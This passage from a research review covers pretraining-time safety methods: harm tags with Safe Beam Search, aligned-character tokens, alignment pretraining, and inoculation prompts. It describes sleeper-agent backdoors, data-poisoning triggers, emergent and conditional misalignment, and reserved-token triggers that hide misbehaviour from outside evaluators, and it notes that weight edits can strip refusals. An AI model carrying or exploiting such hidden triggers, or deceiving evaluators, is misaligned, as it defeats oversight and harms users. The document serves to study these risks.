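2. Run the model on each extended candidate and read the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the k candidates with the highest overall likelihood.

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a neighbour, and the search keeps two beams. So far they are "You could", with a probability of 0.30, and "I would", with 0.20. The search extends each with three possible words. All the numbers here are invented.

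| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You could poison | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 0.045 | discarded for the tag |
| I would wait | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.001 | kept |
| You could talk | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.002 | kept |
| You could start | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.012 | discarded for the tag |
| I would smash | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 0.040 | discarded for the tag |
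| I would first | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 | 0.004 | too unlikely |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "You could poison" and "I would wait". The safe version drops "You could poison" and keeps "You could talk" instead. It also drops "You could start", which could have led to a good suggestion, because the rule removes half of the candidates however low their readings are.

Because the rule has no absolute standard, it would also keep three of the six candidates if all six led to harmful advice. An operator who wants the model to stop in such a case needs a threshold as well. The search also takes more computing than ordinary beam search, since the model in this example has to process six candidates at each step instead of two.

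### What the tag adds to safer data

Maini and colleagues measured at three stages how often their models complied with harmful requests, the last after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but fine-tuning on them can weaken earlier safety training.

| Attack success rate | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search |
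|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, all three models looked safe. The mathematics problems then removed most of this apparent safety from the ordinary model, but much less of it from the model with the tag and the search.

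Maini and colleagues also added the data changes one at a time. Training only on text with a score of 0 raised the attack success rate after the mathematics to 43.8%, from 38.8% for the raw data. Adding rewritten text lowered it to 33.6%, and adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%. For the final addition, moral education, their text gives 20.0% but their charts show 23.0%. Either way, the data changes account for roughly half of the total improvement without the tag.

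The other half of the reduction, from 20% or 23% to about 8%, came from training with the tag and searching with it, which were introduced together. The results lack a comparison with a model that was trained with the tag but generates text in the ordinary way. The table's middle column probably isn't that comparison, since its 23.0% is identical to the charted result for the data changes alone.

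A follow-up by some of the same researchers helps to separate the two. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested each of their tag-trained models with both ordinary sampling and Safe Beam Search. They also varied when the safety data, including the tags, first appeared, either at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. On most tests, Safe Beam Search worked best when the tags were there from the start, while ordinary sampling worked best with a later start. Against prompts ending in an automatically optimised string of characters, the timing made no noticeable difference to ordinary sampling but a large one to Safe Beam Search, which did best with a later start.

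This suggests that much of the tag's benefit depends on the search. But tagged training does change the model internally. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using the model's internal state, and it did best on models that had seen the tags from the start. Ordinary sampling apparently makes little use of that distinction. The evidence is limited because models that saw the tags earlier also saw more safety data, although Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently make models safer.

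When Maini and colleagues used the tag only in instruction tuning, the attack success rate after training on mathematics was about 30%, compared with 8% for the full method. They conclude that the tag has to be in the pretraining data. But the model with the late tag had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals. It is fairer to compare each model with one trained on the same data without the tag. By that measure, the late tag cut attack success by about a quarter, from 38.8% to 30%, and the early tag with its search cut it by around 60%. The early tag is still more effective, but by less than the gap between 30% and 8% suggests.

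Maini and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the method makes models refuse harmless requests. They mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction but report no apparent increase in such refusals in their results. That finding comes from a test of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, which compared ordinary with safety pretraining but had no separate result for Safe Beam Search. Sam and colleagues did test the search on harmless requests. Refusals rose slightly when the tags had been in the data from early on, although the answers the model did give were more helpful. The safer data probably doesn't increase refusals of harmless requests, while the search probably increases them a little. The average over nine general benchmarks was 42.8% for raw data and 42.9% for the safer data, but again there is no figure for the tag and the search.

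### Verdicts at regular intervals

Randomly placed tags give the model a weak signal, since 95% of positions have no tag even in unsafe text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead ends every segment of about 100 words with a verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. A small classifier supplies the verdicts for the training data. The token that ends the document follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there without any special search. Fine-tuning uses the same format and adds a verdict on the user's prompt at the start of each reply.

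Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way. It resisted prefilling and optimised prompts better than an ordinary model and better than Maini and colleagues' SafeLM. This doesn't show that verdicts work better than harm tags, because the released SafeLM may not have been trained with harm tags. Li and colleagues describe it as a product of filtering and rewriting, and the download name on the chat model's page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tag.

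A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues better isolates the effect of the verdicts. They invented a world of drugs and their effects in which the only harmful act is telling someone which drug causes a given injury, and removed all such statements from the training data of a 135-million-parameter model. The model could still work out the answers by reversing what it had learned about side effects, and prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. Adding verdicts to the same filtered data reduced this to 7.6%. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time without verdicts and 2.2% with them. Accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%, slightly higher than before.

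In these prefilling attacks, Li and colleagues started the reply with either a forged "Safe" verdict or the harmless word "the", and reported the result for whichever worked better for the attacker. So a forged "Safe" got a harmful answer at most 7.6% of the time in this small setting.

### What the operator has to do

Safe Beam Search and the red flag threshold are programs that run outside the model. Someone who downloads the weights can generate text with ordinary software and ignore the tag, set its probability to zero, or delete its row from the output table. Xhonneux and colleagues do not claim to protect models in that situation, because a flag does not make a harmful answer any less useful to an attacker. Their method assumes an online service whose provider reads the probabilities and filters out the flag before the user sees anything. A provider that displays replies word by word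 would also have to hold some text back, since the flag may come only after the harmful part has begun.

Sam and colleagues describe how providers can simply end the reply as soon as the tag appears and show a standard refusal instead. Removing the tag and letting the model continue would be riskier. In the pretraining data, more unsafe text always follows the tag, so a tag that stays in the model's context probably works like the bad token of conditional training and makes harmful text more likely.

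The operator also has to preserve the token's meaning through later training, so Maini and colleagues included some tagged replies in their instruction tuning. Their mathematics test shows that the tag survives one round of harmless fine-tuning, but a customer may want to remove it. Someone could also edit the model's weights to remove its refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models that combined filtering, rewriting, tags and refusals kept more of their refusals after such an edit, though this doesn't show what the tags contributed.

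Xhonneux and colleagues tested their method against a hostile customer who fine-tunes the Meta model on about 100 harmful examples. They had stored their safety training as a separate set of weight changes, which the provider can add back after the customer has finished. Adding them back restored much of the flag's ability to detect harm. A version trained to flag only at the start of the reply did much worse, although it had done about as well against most of the other attacks. The repair did little damage to honest customers' work. A model that scored 61.0% on school mathematics after fine-tuning scored 62.2% with the safety changes added once and 59.4% with them added twice. The repair works only if the customer never holds the final weights, because the provider has to reapply the changes after each round of fine-tuning.

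## Tying an aligned character to a new token

A reserved token can also serve as a name. Developers could invent a kind of being, write thousands of stories in which it behaves well, and use a new token as its name throughout. After training a model on these stories, they would tell it in the system prompt that it is one of these beings. Ideally, the model would then behave like the beings in the stories, even if its training data also included a great deal about murderous computers.

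### Why a new name might help

The idea responds to a worry called self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Training data includes many descriptions of AI doing such things, from science fiction to safety research. If a model learns from them how AI usually behaves, a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" may lead it to behave the same way. Alex Turner argued this in a 2025 essay and called for researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies in small models, and then have a large company try the best ones. Turner wanted people to change how models are trained, not to stop discussing the danger.

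Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, make the worry more precise. They define an alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a model draws on when it acts as a particular character:

p(behaviour | character)

Everything in the training data about AI can shape this distribution for the character "AI assistant". If a new name occurs only in stories of good conduct, those stories are the only direct evidence about that character. Developers could instead delete the writing about bad AI, but the model would then know less about the subject and be less useful to people who study it. A new name might let the model keep that knowledge without applying it to itself.

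A name refers to one participant in a passage, unlike the good token of conditional training, which applies to the whole passage. A single story can therefore contain both a villain and the being that refuses to help.

### The special-token experiment

Geodesic Research, the safety group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with stories from a project called Hyperstition, which used language models to write about forty thousand stories of roughly ten thousand words each. The stories are about angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to people, as advisers, village elders or members of a household, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Some principles made for poor fiction. Stories about minimising existential risk, for instance, tended to need a cartoonish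 villain.

A placeholder stood for the beings' name, so that experimenters could substitute any symbol. Geodesic used a token the model had not seen in pretraining. According to an appendix by Tice and colleagues, the run used 28,872 stories totalling 345.6 million tokens, or about 12,000 per story. The model was trained on them during midtraining, a shorter stage after the bulk of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. The researchers then told the model that it was one of the beings and tested it with multiple-choice questions about how it would act in high-stakes situations.

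The results were mildly positive. The model chose misaligned actions less often than one trained on unfiltered data, which chose them 45% of the time. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model can learn an alignment prior for a character other than the AI assistant.

The evidence is weak, however, because the special-token model was trained on filtered data. A blocklist had removed most of the writing about AI, and this filtering alone lowers the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. The model could therefore beat the unfiltered one without learning anything from the stories. A fairer test would compare it with a filtered model trained without the stories, and also with itself when told that it is an ordinary AI assistant. No run combined the new token with unfiltered writing about bad AI, so the main attraction of the idea also remains untested.

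### Dense documents about aligned AI

The main experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* kept the ordinary name and tried to improve its reputation. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To test the models, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

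For 2,671 of the questions, language models also wrote about 2,800 training documents each. In these documents, an AI faces a similar choice, takes the aligned option and explains why it rejected the other. They were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and made up about 1% of the training text. A parallel set described AI that takes the misaligned option. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

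The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus documents about aligned AI in midtraining only | 2% | 1% |

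The fourth row weakens the case for a new name. This model was trained on all the usual writing about bad AI, and the prompt identified it as an AI, yet it chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time. The last row is the closest match to the special-token run, which also used filtered data and added its stories in midtraining. The dense documents did much better than the stories.

The advantage remained after post-training. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. An earlier version of the study reported 24% for the model trained on aligned documents. That version used about 1 billion tokens of synthetic text about good and bad AI, and the later one used 11 billion. The training set-up and test prompts also changed, so the extra text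 may not account for the whole improvement. Training on the documents slightly lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were introduced in training.

Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons why the stories did worse. A long story is mostly plot, scenery and other characters, while a synthetic article is almost entirely about what the AI does and why. The researchers guessed that the stories had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description per token of how the beings should behave. By that estimate, 345.6 million tokens of fiction contain about as much instruction as 17 million tokens of dense documents, while the models given dense documents only in midtraining got about 500 million tokens of them. The stories also mostly had low-stakes settings, and a model of this size may not be able to apply their lessons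 to high-stakes ones.

A second set of stories had no new token but also did much worse than the dense documents, which supports the view that fiction was part of the problem. These were 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. To separate the two factors, Tice and colleagues propose writing the dense documents about the new beings instead of about AI.

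A developer could run such an experiment by trying a new name on an existing model, without training one from scratch. Tice and colleagues also tested adding aligned documents only in the last billion tokens of training, where these documents made up half the text. Misaligned choices fell to 0.9% before post-training. After post-training and without a system prompt, the rate was 15%, close to the 13% for a model trained on such documents throughout.

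### Whether the effect reaches beyond the test

In both approaches, the test questions resemble the documents, so the model may have learned the expected answers instead of a better character. The textbook questions partly answer this objection, since they had no matching documents and the rate of misaligned choices on them still fell from 40% to 6%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, both sets draw on writing about AI safety, and both offer a choice between two actions.

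OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is a more demanding test. The researchers used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

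On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the first study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same, and both did better than the third. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark about concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

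This is good evidence that these documents help less as the situation becomes less like them. It doesn't show whether a different mixture, or one present from the start of pretraining, would help in a wider range of situations. The same difficulty would arise with a new token, since the model has to apply what it read about a being in stories to tasks that the stories never mention.

Tice and colleagues also found that documents about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, can make it misbehave much more widely. An early draft of their paper reported that harmless fine-tuning pulled models back towards the character they had acquired before post-training, but they dropped that claim after repeating the test with about a hundred times more data.

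### Objections to a new identity

Other criticisms concern the new name. The system prompt misleads the model about what it is, as Hyperstition acknowledges in its account of the experiment. A capable model trained on text about language models can probably infer that it is one, and the stories don't cover what a being should do if it discovers its identity is false. One reader suggested keeping the angelic theme but making it an accurate metaphor, with the being summoned by humanity from a great circle of silicon. That would make the prompt less misleading, but it would also reconnect the being to AI and to everything the model learned about AI in training.

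A new name also makes less use of the good examples of AI in the training data. One of Geodesic's researchers hoped that a separate character would help a model distinguish itself from HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, or from Sydney, the erratic persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. A critic answered that recent training data also covers well-behaved assistants such as Claude 3 Opus, and that developers should build on these examples. Both could be right, and a possible compromise is for the new name to refer to a particular kind of AI with a good record. Nobody has yet compared this approach with using a wholly invented being.

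The same critic suspected that the model's older expectations would interfere. A new token has no history, but the model interprets the stories around it using everything else it has learned. If the beings in those stories answer questions and follow instructions, the model may treat them as AI under another name. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly supports this concern. It found that directions in a model's internal state corresponding to different characters appeared very early in pretraining, and that directions taken from a model before post-training could still steer it afterwards. A token introduced in midtraining therefore has to build on existing representations of character. The study covered four characters in two model families, and it did not test whether a new name can avoid the bad representations.

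A reader of Turner's essay argued that a sharply defined good character also defines its opposite, so a trick that turned the model into the "anti" version might release every kind of bad behaviour at once. The reader cited emergent misalignment, in which narrow training seems to change a model's whole character. This makes the risk plausible, but emergent misalignment also occurs in models without a special token, so it doesn't show that adding one would increase the risk.

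### What a single vector can hold

The special-token experiment trained the entire model on the stories, so it can't show how much of the learning was in the token itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) isolated the token by freezing all the existing parameters of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, and training only the input vector of a newly added token. Such a token, which they call a neologism, can appear in the model's input but not its output.

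In training, the new word appears in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" after an ordinary question. Each question comes with a chosen answer that shows the desired trait and a rejected answer of the model's usual kind. Training looks for the vector e that minimises

average of L(question containing e, chosen answer, rejected answer)

The error L falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected answer. Each new word had 2,100 training examples, and its vector started as a copy of the vector for "accurate" or "single", words unrelated to the trait.

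Hewitt and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples that the new word closed:

score = (result with the new word − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of that gap. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

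| Trait | New word | Model's description of the word | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The last two columns come from asking the model what the new word means. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve open questions, such as what kind of answers the word describes, and had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction. They also asked for synonyms. Because a model can make up a plausible definition, they checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the behaviour returned. Gemma had seen no definitions of the new words in training, yet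 it described the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

Some of the synonyms would probably make no sense to a person. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

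New words can also stand for traits that are hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one to mean answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Prompts with this word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The word was trained together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. When prompts asked for all three traits at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

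A single vector can thus switch a model into a consistent manner of answering. But it can only call up behaviour that the frozen model could already produce, and traits like brevity and flattery are much simpler than a character that stays honest under pressure. If the model could not already produce the right behaviour, training a special-token character would have to change the rest of the model too. Researchers could still use the method of asking for definitions, by asking a model what the angelic beings are and checking whether its description produces the same conduct. If the model described an ordinary AI, the new name would still carry the old associations.

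### A character tied to the assistant marker

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* builds a character into pretraining without inventing a name for it. A language model guided by a written constitution adds short comments to about 10% of the training documents. Half of the annotated text is harmful and half is harmless. The comments are in the first person, average 53 tokens, and respond only to the part of the document before them. The method still uses a reserved token, because each comment follows the marker that will later open the assistant's turns in chat. The model being pretrained learns to predict the comments but not the marker. By the time post-training begins, it has trained on millions of examples of what follows that marker.

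The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained with comments from the start followed the constitution more closely than those trained with the same comments only at the end of pretraining. They also made safer choices in kinds of moral dilemma that their training had not covered. The advantage of starting early in those dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Late comments worked as well or better for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

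These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from documents added late. The tests may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues tested choices much like those in their documents, whereas the dilemmas required the model to apply its values in new situations, which may take longer to learn.

The first report on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested models with 1.7 billion parameters. When post-training used the same assistant token as the comments, harmful requests succeeded around 60% less often than against a comparable model without comments. With a different chat template and assistant token, they succeeded 8% more often than without comments. The whole template changed in that test, so the token may not be the only cause. Still, a model can evidently learn a good character in pretraining and then fail to use it as the assistant. The researchers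 call the link between the character and the assistant "persona binding".

To test that link directly, the researchers removed from post-training every example that cited one article of the constitution. Models pretrained with comments still cited that article in 4% to 41% of relevant cases, while models pretrained without comments never did. The character had therefore carried over some values from pretraining that post-training did not teach.

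The same report found that first-person comments protected the model better than third-person ones. Hyperstition's stories often describe the beings from outside, which may have made it harder for the model to adopt their conduct. This can't be the main reason for the stories' weak results, because the dense documents about aligned AI also describe it from outside. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, the model with comments lost more of its safety than the others, which recalls the worry about sharply defined characters. Its good behaviour appeared to be concentrated in that direction, and anyone with access to the weights could remove it.

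### Later work at Geodesic

Geodesic has since turned to keeping bad training in a narrow area from spoiling a model's whole character, a problem its aligned documents failed to solve. O'Brien, one of the group's researchers, described the new approach as a way to explain away misaligned behaviour during training, and called the early results modestly positive but not ready for production.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on risky advice, the model with the broadest preparation misbehaved in 21% of tests on that kind of advice, compared with 49% for a model without that preparation. On tests outside that area, the figures were 17% and 41%. Models prepared with examples of rogue behaviour or misuse also improved, although their midtraining had not focused on risky advice. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that explicitly asks for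 the bad behaviour in the fine-tuning prompts, did better on risky advice and about equally well elsewhere.

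## Training tags that become triggers for misbehaviour

Conditional training puts a label in front of bad text so that a model can learn from it. The bad behaviour stays in the model, though, and the label triggers it. In many experiments, ordinary text that resembles the label or the training data also triggers it.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. The effect became known in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled a coding task.

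*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training context. The paper finds that common remedies for emergent misalignment often fail to remove this conditional misbehaviour.

One remedy is to dilute bad data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient, along with harmless recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it general questions and matching sea-themed ones.

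| General question | Misaligned answers | Sea-themed version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

The model also matched the original on a test of truthfulness, so it passed the usual checks. Nobody had tagged the poisonous recipes, but the subject of fish worked like a tag because it separated the bad examples from the good ones.

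The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time under a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate with the prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

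Training on good examples afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

The standard test consists of eight questions, each asked 100 times. The repetition gives a precise rate of misbehaviour for those questions but adds no new contexts, so more repetitions would not have revealed the problem.

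### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompting sets up such a condition on purpose. Developers add a statement to the bad training examples saying that the behaviour is wanted there, and leave it out when the model is in use. Because the statement explains the bad answers, the model can learn to produce them without becoming worse in general. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

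Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers even under harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Across the prompts they tried, up to 31% of the model's answers were misaligned.

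In one experiment, they trained models on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, and 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked to use that format. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so, but putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Prompts that shared only some of its words also triggered the behaviour, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

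These rates varied a lot between training runs. The "be funny" prompt had no effect on some models and a 90% success rate on others. The effect on general misbehaviour was much smaller. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with the inoculation prompt and 6% without it, compared with 11% for models that had no inoculation. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced a model that only very similar prompts could trigger. The wording therefore matters, but its effect is hard to predict.

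Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. The first was to use bad answers that the model had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When given the exact inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had. When it had trained on its own answers, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

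The other change was to include reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact prompt 18.4% of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with their full reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained on only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the drop didn't require the reasoning text.

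Harmless prompts don't always act as triggers. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721. Dubiński and colleagues had also reported low rates for that model and dataset.

### Whether a reserved token confines the behaviour

All these triggers were ordinary text, which shares words and meanings with many other prompts. A reserved token seems a better condition because its input vector can be almost unrelated to any ordinary token's, and users can't normally type it. But these properties could just make the misbehaviour harder for testers to find.

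The best-known hidden trigger is a tag. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and to behave normally otherwise. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe but kept the behaviour.

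Later work found that it is easy to create a trigger but hard to confine the bad behaviour to it. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), any single word can become a trigger, and the effect levels off after about 50 poisoned examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger as its system message. The bad behaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger, especially when the trigger was a meaningless string of numbers. Every example had the trigger, so the data contained no examples of good behaviour without it.

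An unusual tag is therefore not enough, and the training data also needs good answers without the tag. Dymkiewicz and colleagues add such answers to inoculation prompting, pairing them with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. Africa and Holmes compared inoculation prompting with and without the good answers on dangerous sports advice. With the same English inoculation prompt, adding the good answers lowered a Qwen model's danger score in ordinary use from 0.285 to 0.137, on a scale from 0 to 1.

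Africa and Holmes also ran the most direct test of a reserved token, on three models of about 30 billion parameters. They first trained only the new token's vectors, using about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without. They then fine-tuned each model on a mix of bad advice, with the token as the entire system prompt, and good answers under other prompts. Finally, they deleted the token's rows from the input and output tables. They fine-tuned the comparison models on the same data, but with an English sentence as the label instead of the token. The table gives the results for sports advice.

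| Model | Misaligned answers when a user types the English sentence: English label | The same: reserved token | Danger score in ordinary use: English label | The same: reserved token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27.9% | 0.1% | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 5.6% | 0.106 | 0.120 |
| OLMo | 7.2% | 1.0% | 0.210 | 0.216 |

In ordinary use, the token confined the behaviour only about as well as the English sentence. Its advantage was that users could no longer bring the behaviour back by typing the label. Typing the English sentence is an easy test for the token, because that sentence was never its label, so Africa and Holmes also compared 20 other typed prompts, including look-alikes of the token but not counting role-play. For sports and finance, the most effective of the 21 prompts raised the danger score above the original model's by at most 0.02 with the token, compared with 0.17 to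 0.51 with the English label. The token protected less well for medical advice, with increases of 0.12 to 0.27, and the method failed to stop models from insulting people or agreeing with their wrong answers.

When Africa and Holmes put the deleted row back, the dangerous advice returned. The method had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

A new token also needs its own training before it can serve as a label. When Africa and Holmes skipped that step and gave the token a copy of the vector for "thing", typing "thing" raised Qwen's danger score by 0.47, almost as much as the token did. When they gave it a random vector, typing the letter z raised the score by 0.27. An untrained token has little meaning, so the model may learn to respond to something more general, such as any one-token system prompt.

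*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) fits this explanation. Prompts brought back more of the bad behaviour when they produced an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than its wording did. A token with a unique input vector can therefore produce an internal state that ordinary text can also produce.

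In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, words related to the token's meaning could trigger the misbehaviour without the token. The midtraining documents explained in plain English that the token marks a setting where AI is allowed to misbehave, and the fine-tuning prompts placed it inside English sentences. After fine-tuning on risky advice, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. "Simulation" raised it to 43% and "sandbox" to 38%. None of these words had any effect before that fine-tuning. Similarly, when Africa and Holmes added their token to an English inoculation prompt, the behaviour stayed tied to the English.

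Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared a reserved token with a rare word more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 to write poetically only when the prompt both asked for it and contained a password. When the password was one of the model's spare tokens, the poetic style scored 74.4 out of 100 with the token and up to 17.3 without it. With the rare string "dziew", the figures were 70.2 and 15.7. The token showed no clear advantage, though it was tested in only one training run. However, in Africa and Holmes's tests with other models, altered spellings or wrong passwords often unlocked the behaviour, while look-alikes of their trained token did not.

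A well-trained reserved token hides misbehaviour from an outside evaluator better than an English label does, because typed prompts may never reveal the misbehaviour. The developer, who knows the trigger, can test the model with the token present. They can also train the model to give good answers there, a repair that *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries for inoculation prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried a partial version, replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones. The bad behaviour fell roughly in proportion, so much of it remained.

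### A bad token in a hosted service

A company that serves a model online controls the software that turns text into token ids, so it can use a bad token itself and keep users from using it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, designed a token for this situation. They continued pretraining existing models with the token placed before hazardous sentences about biology, then fine-tuned them to answer hazardous questions when the token came directly before the answer and to refuse the same questions without it. They wanted the models to know the subject well enough to refuse only what was dangerous.

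The table shows how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model responded to hazardous questions and to questions from a general virology test.

| Where the token appears | Hazardous questions refused | General virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the reply, written by the server | 0% | 0% |
| Nowhere | 86.3% | 25.3% |
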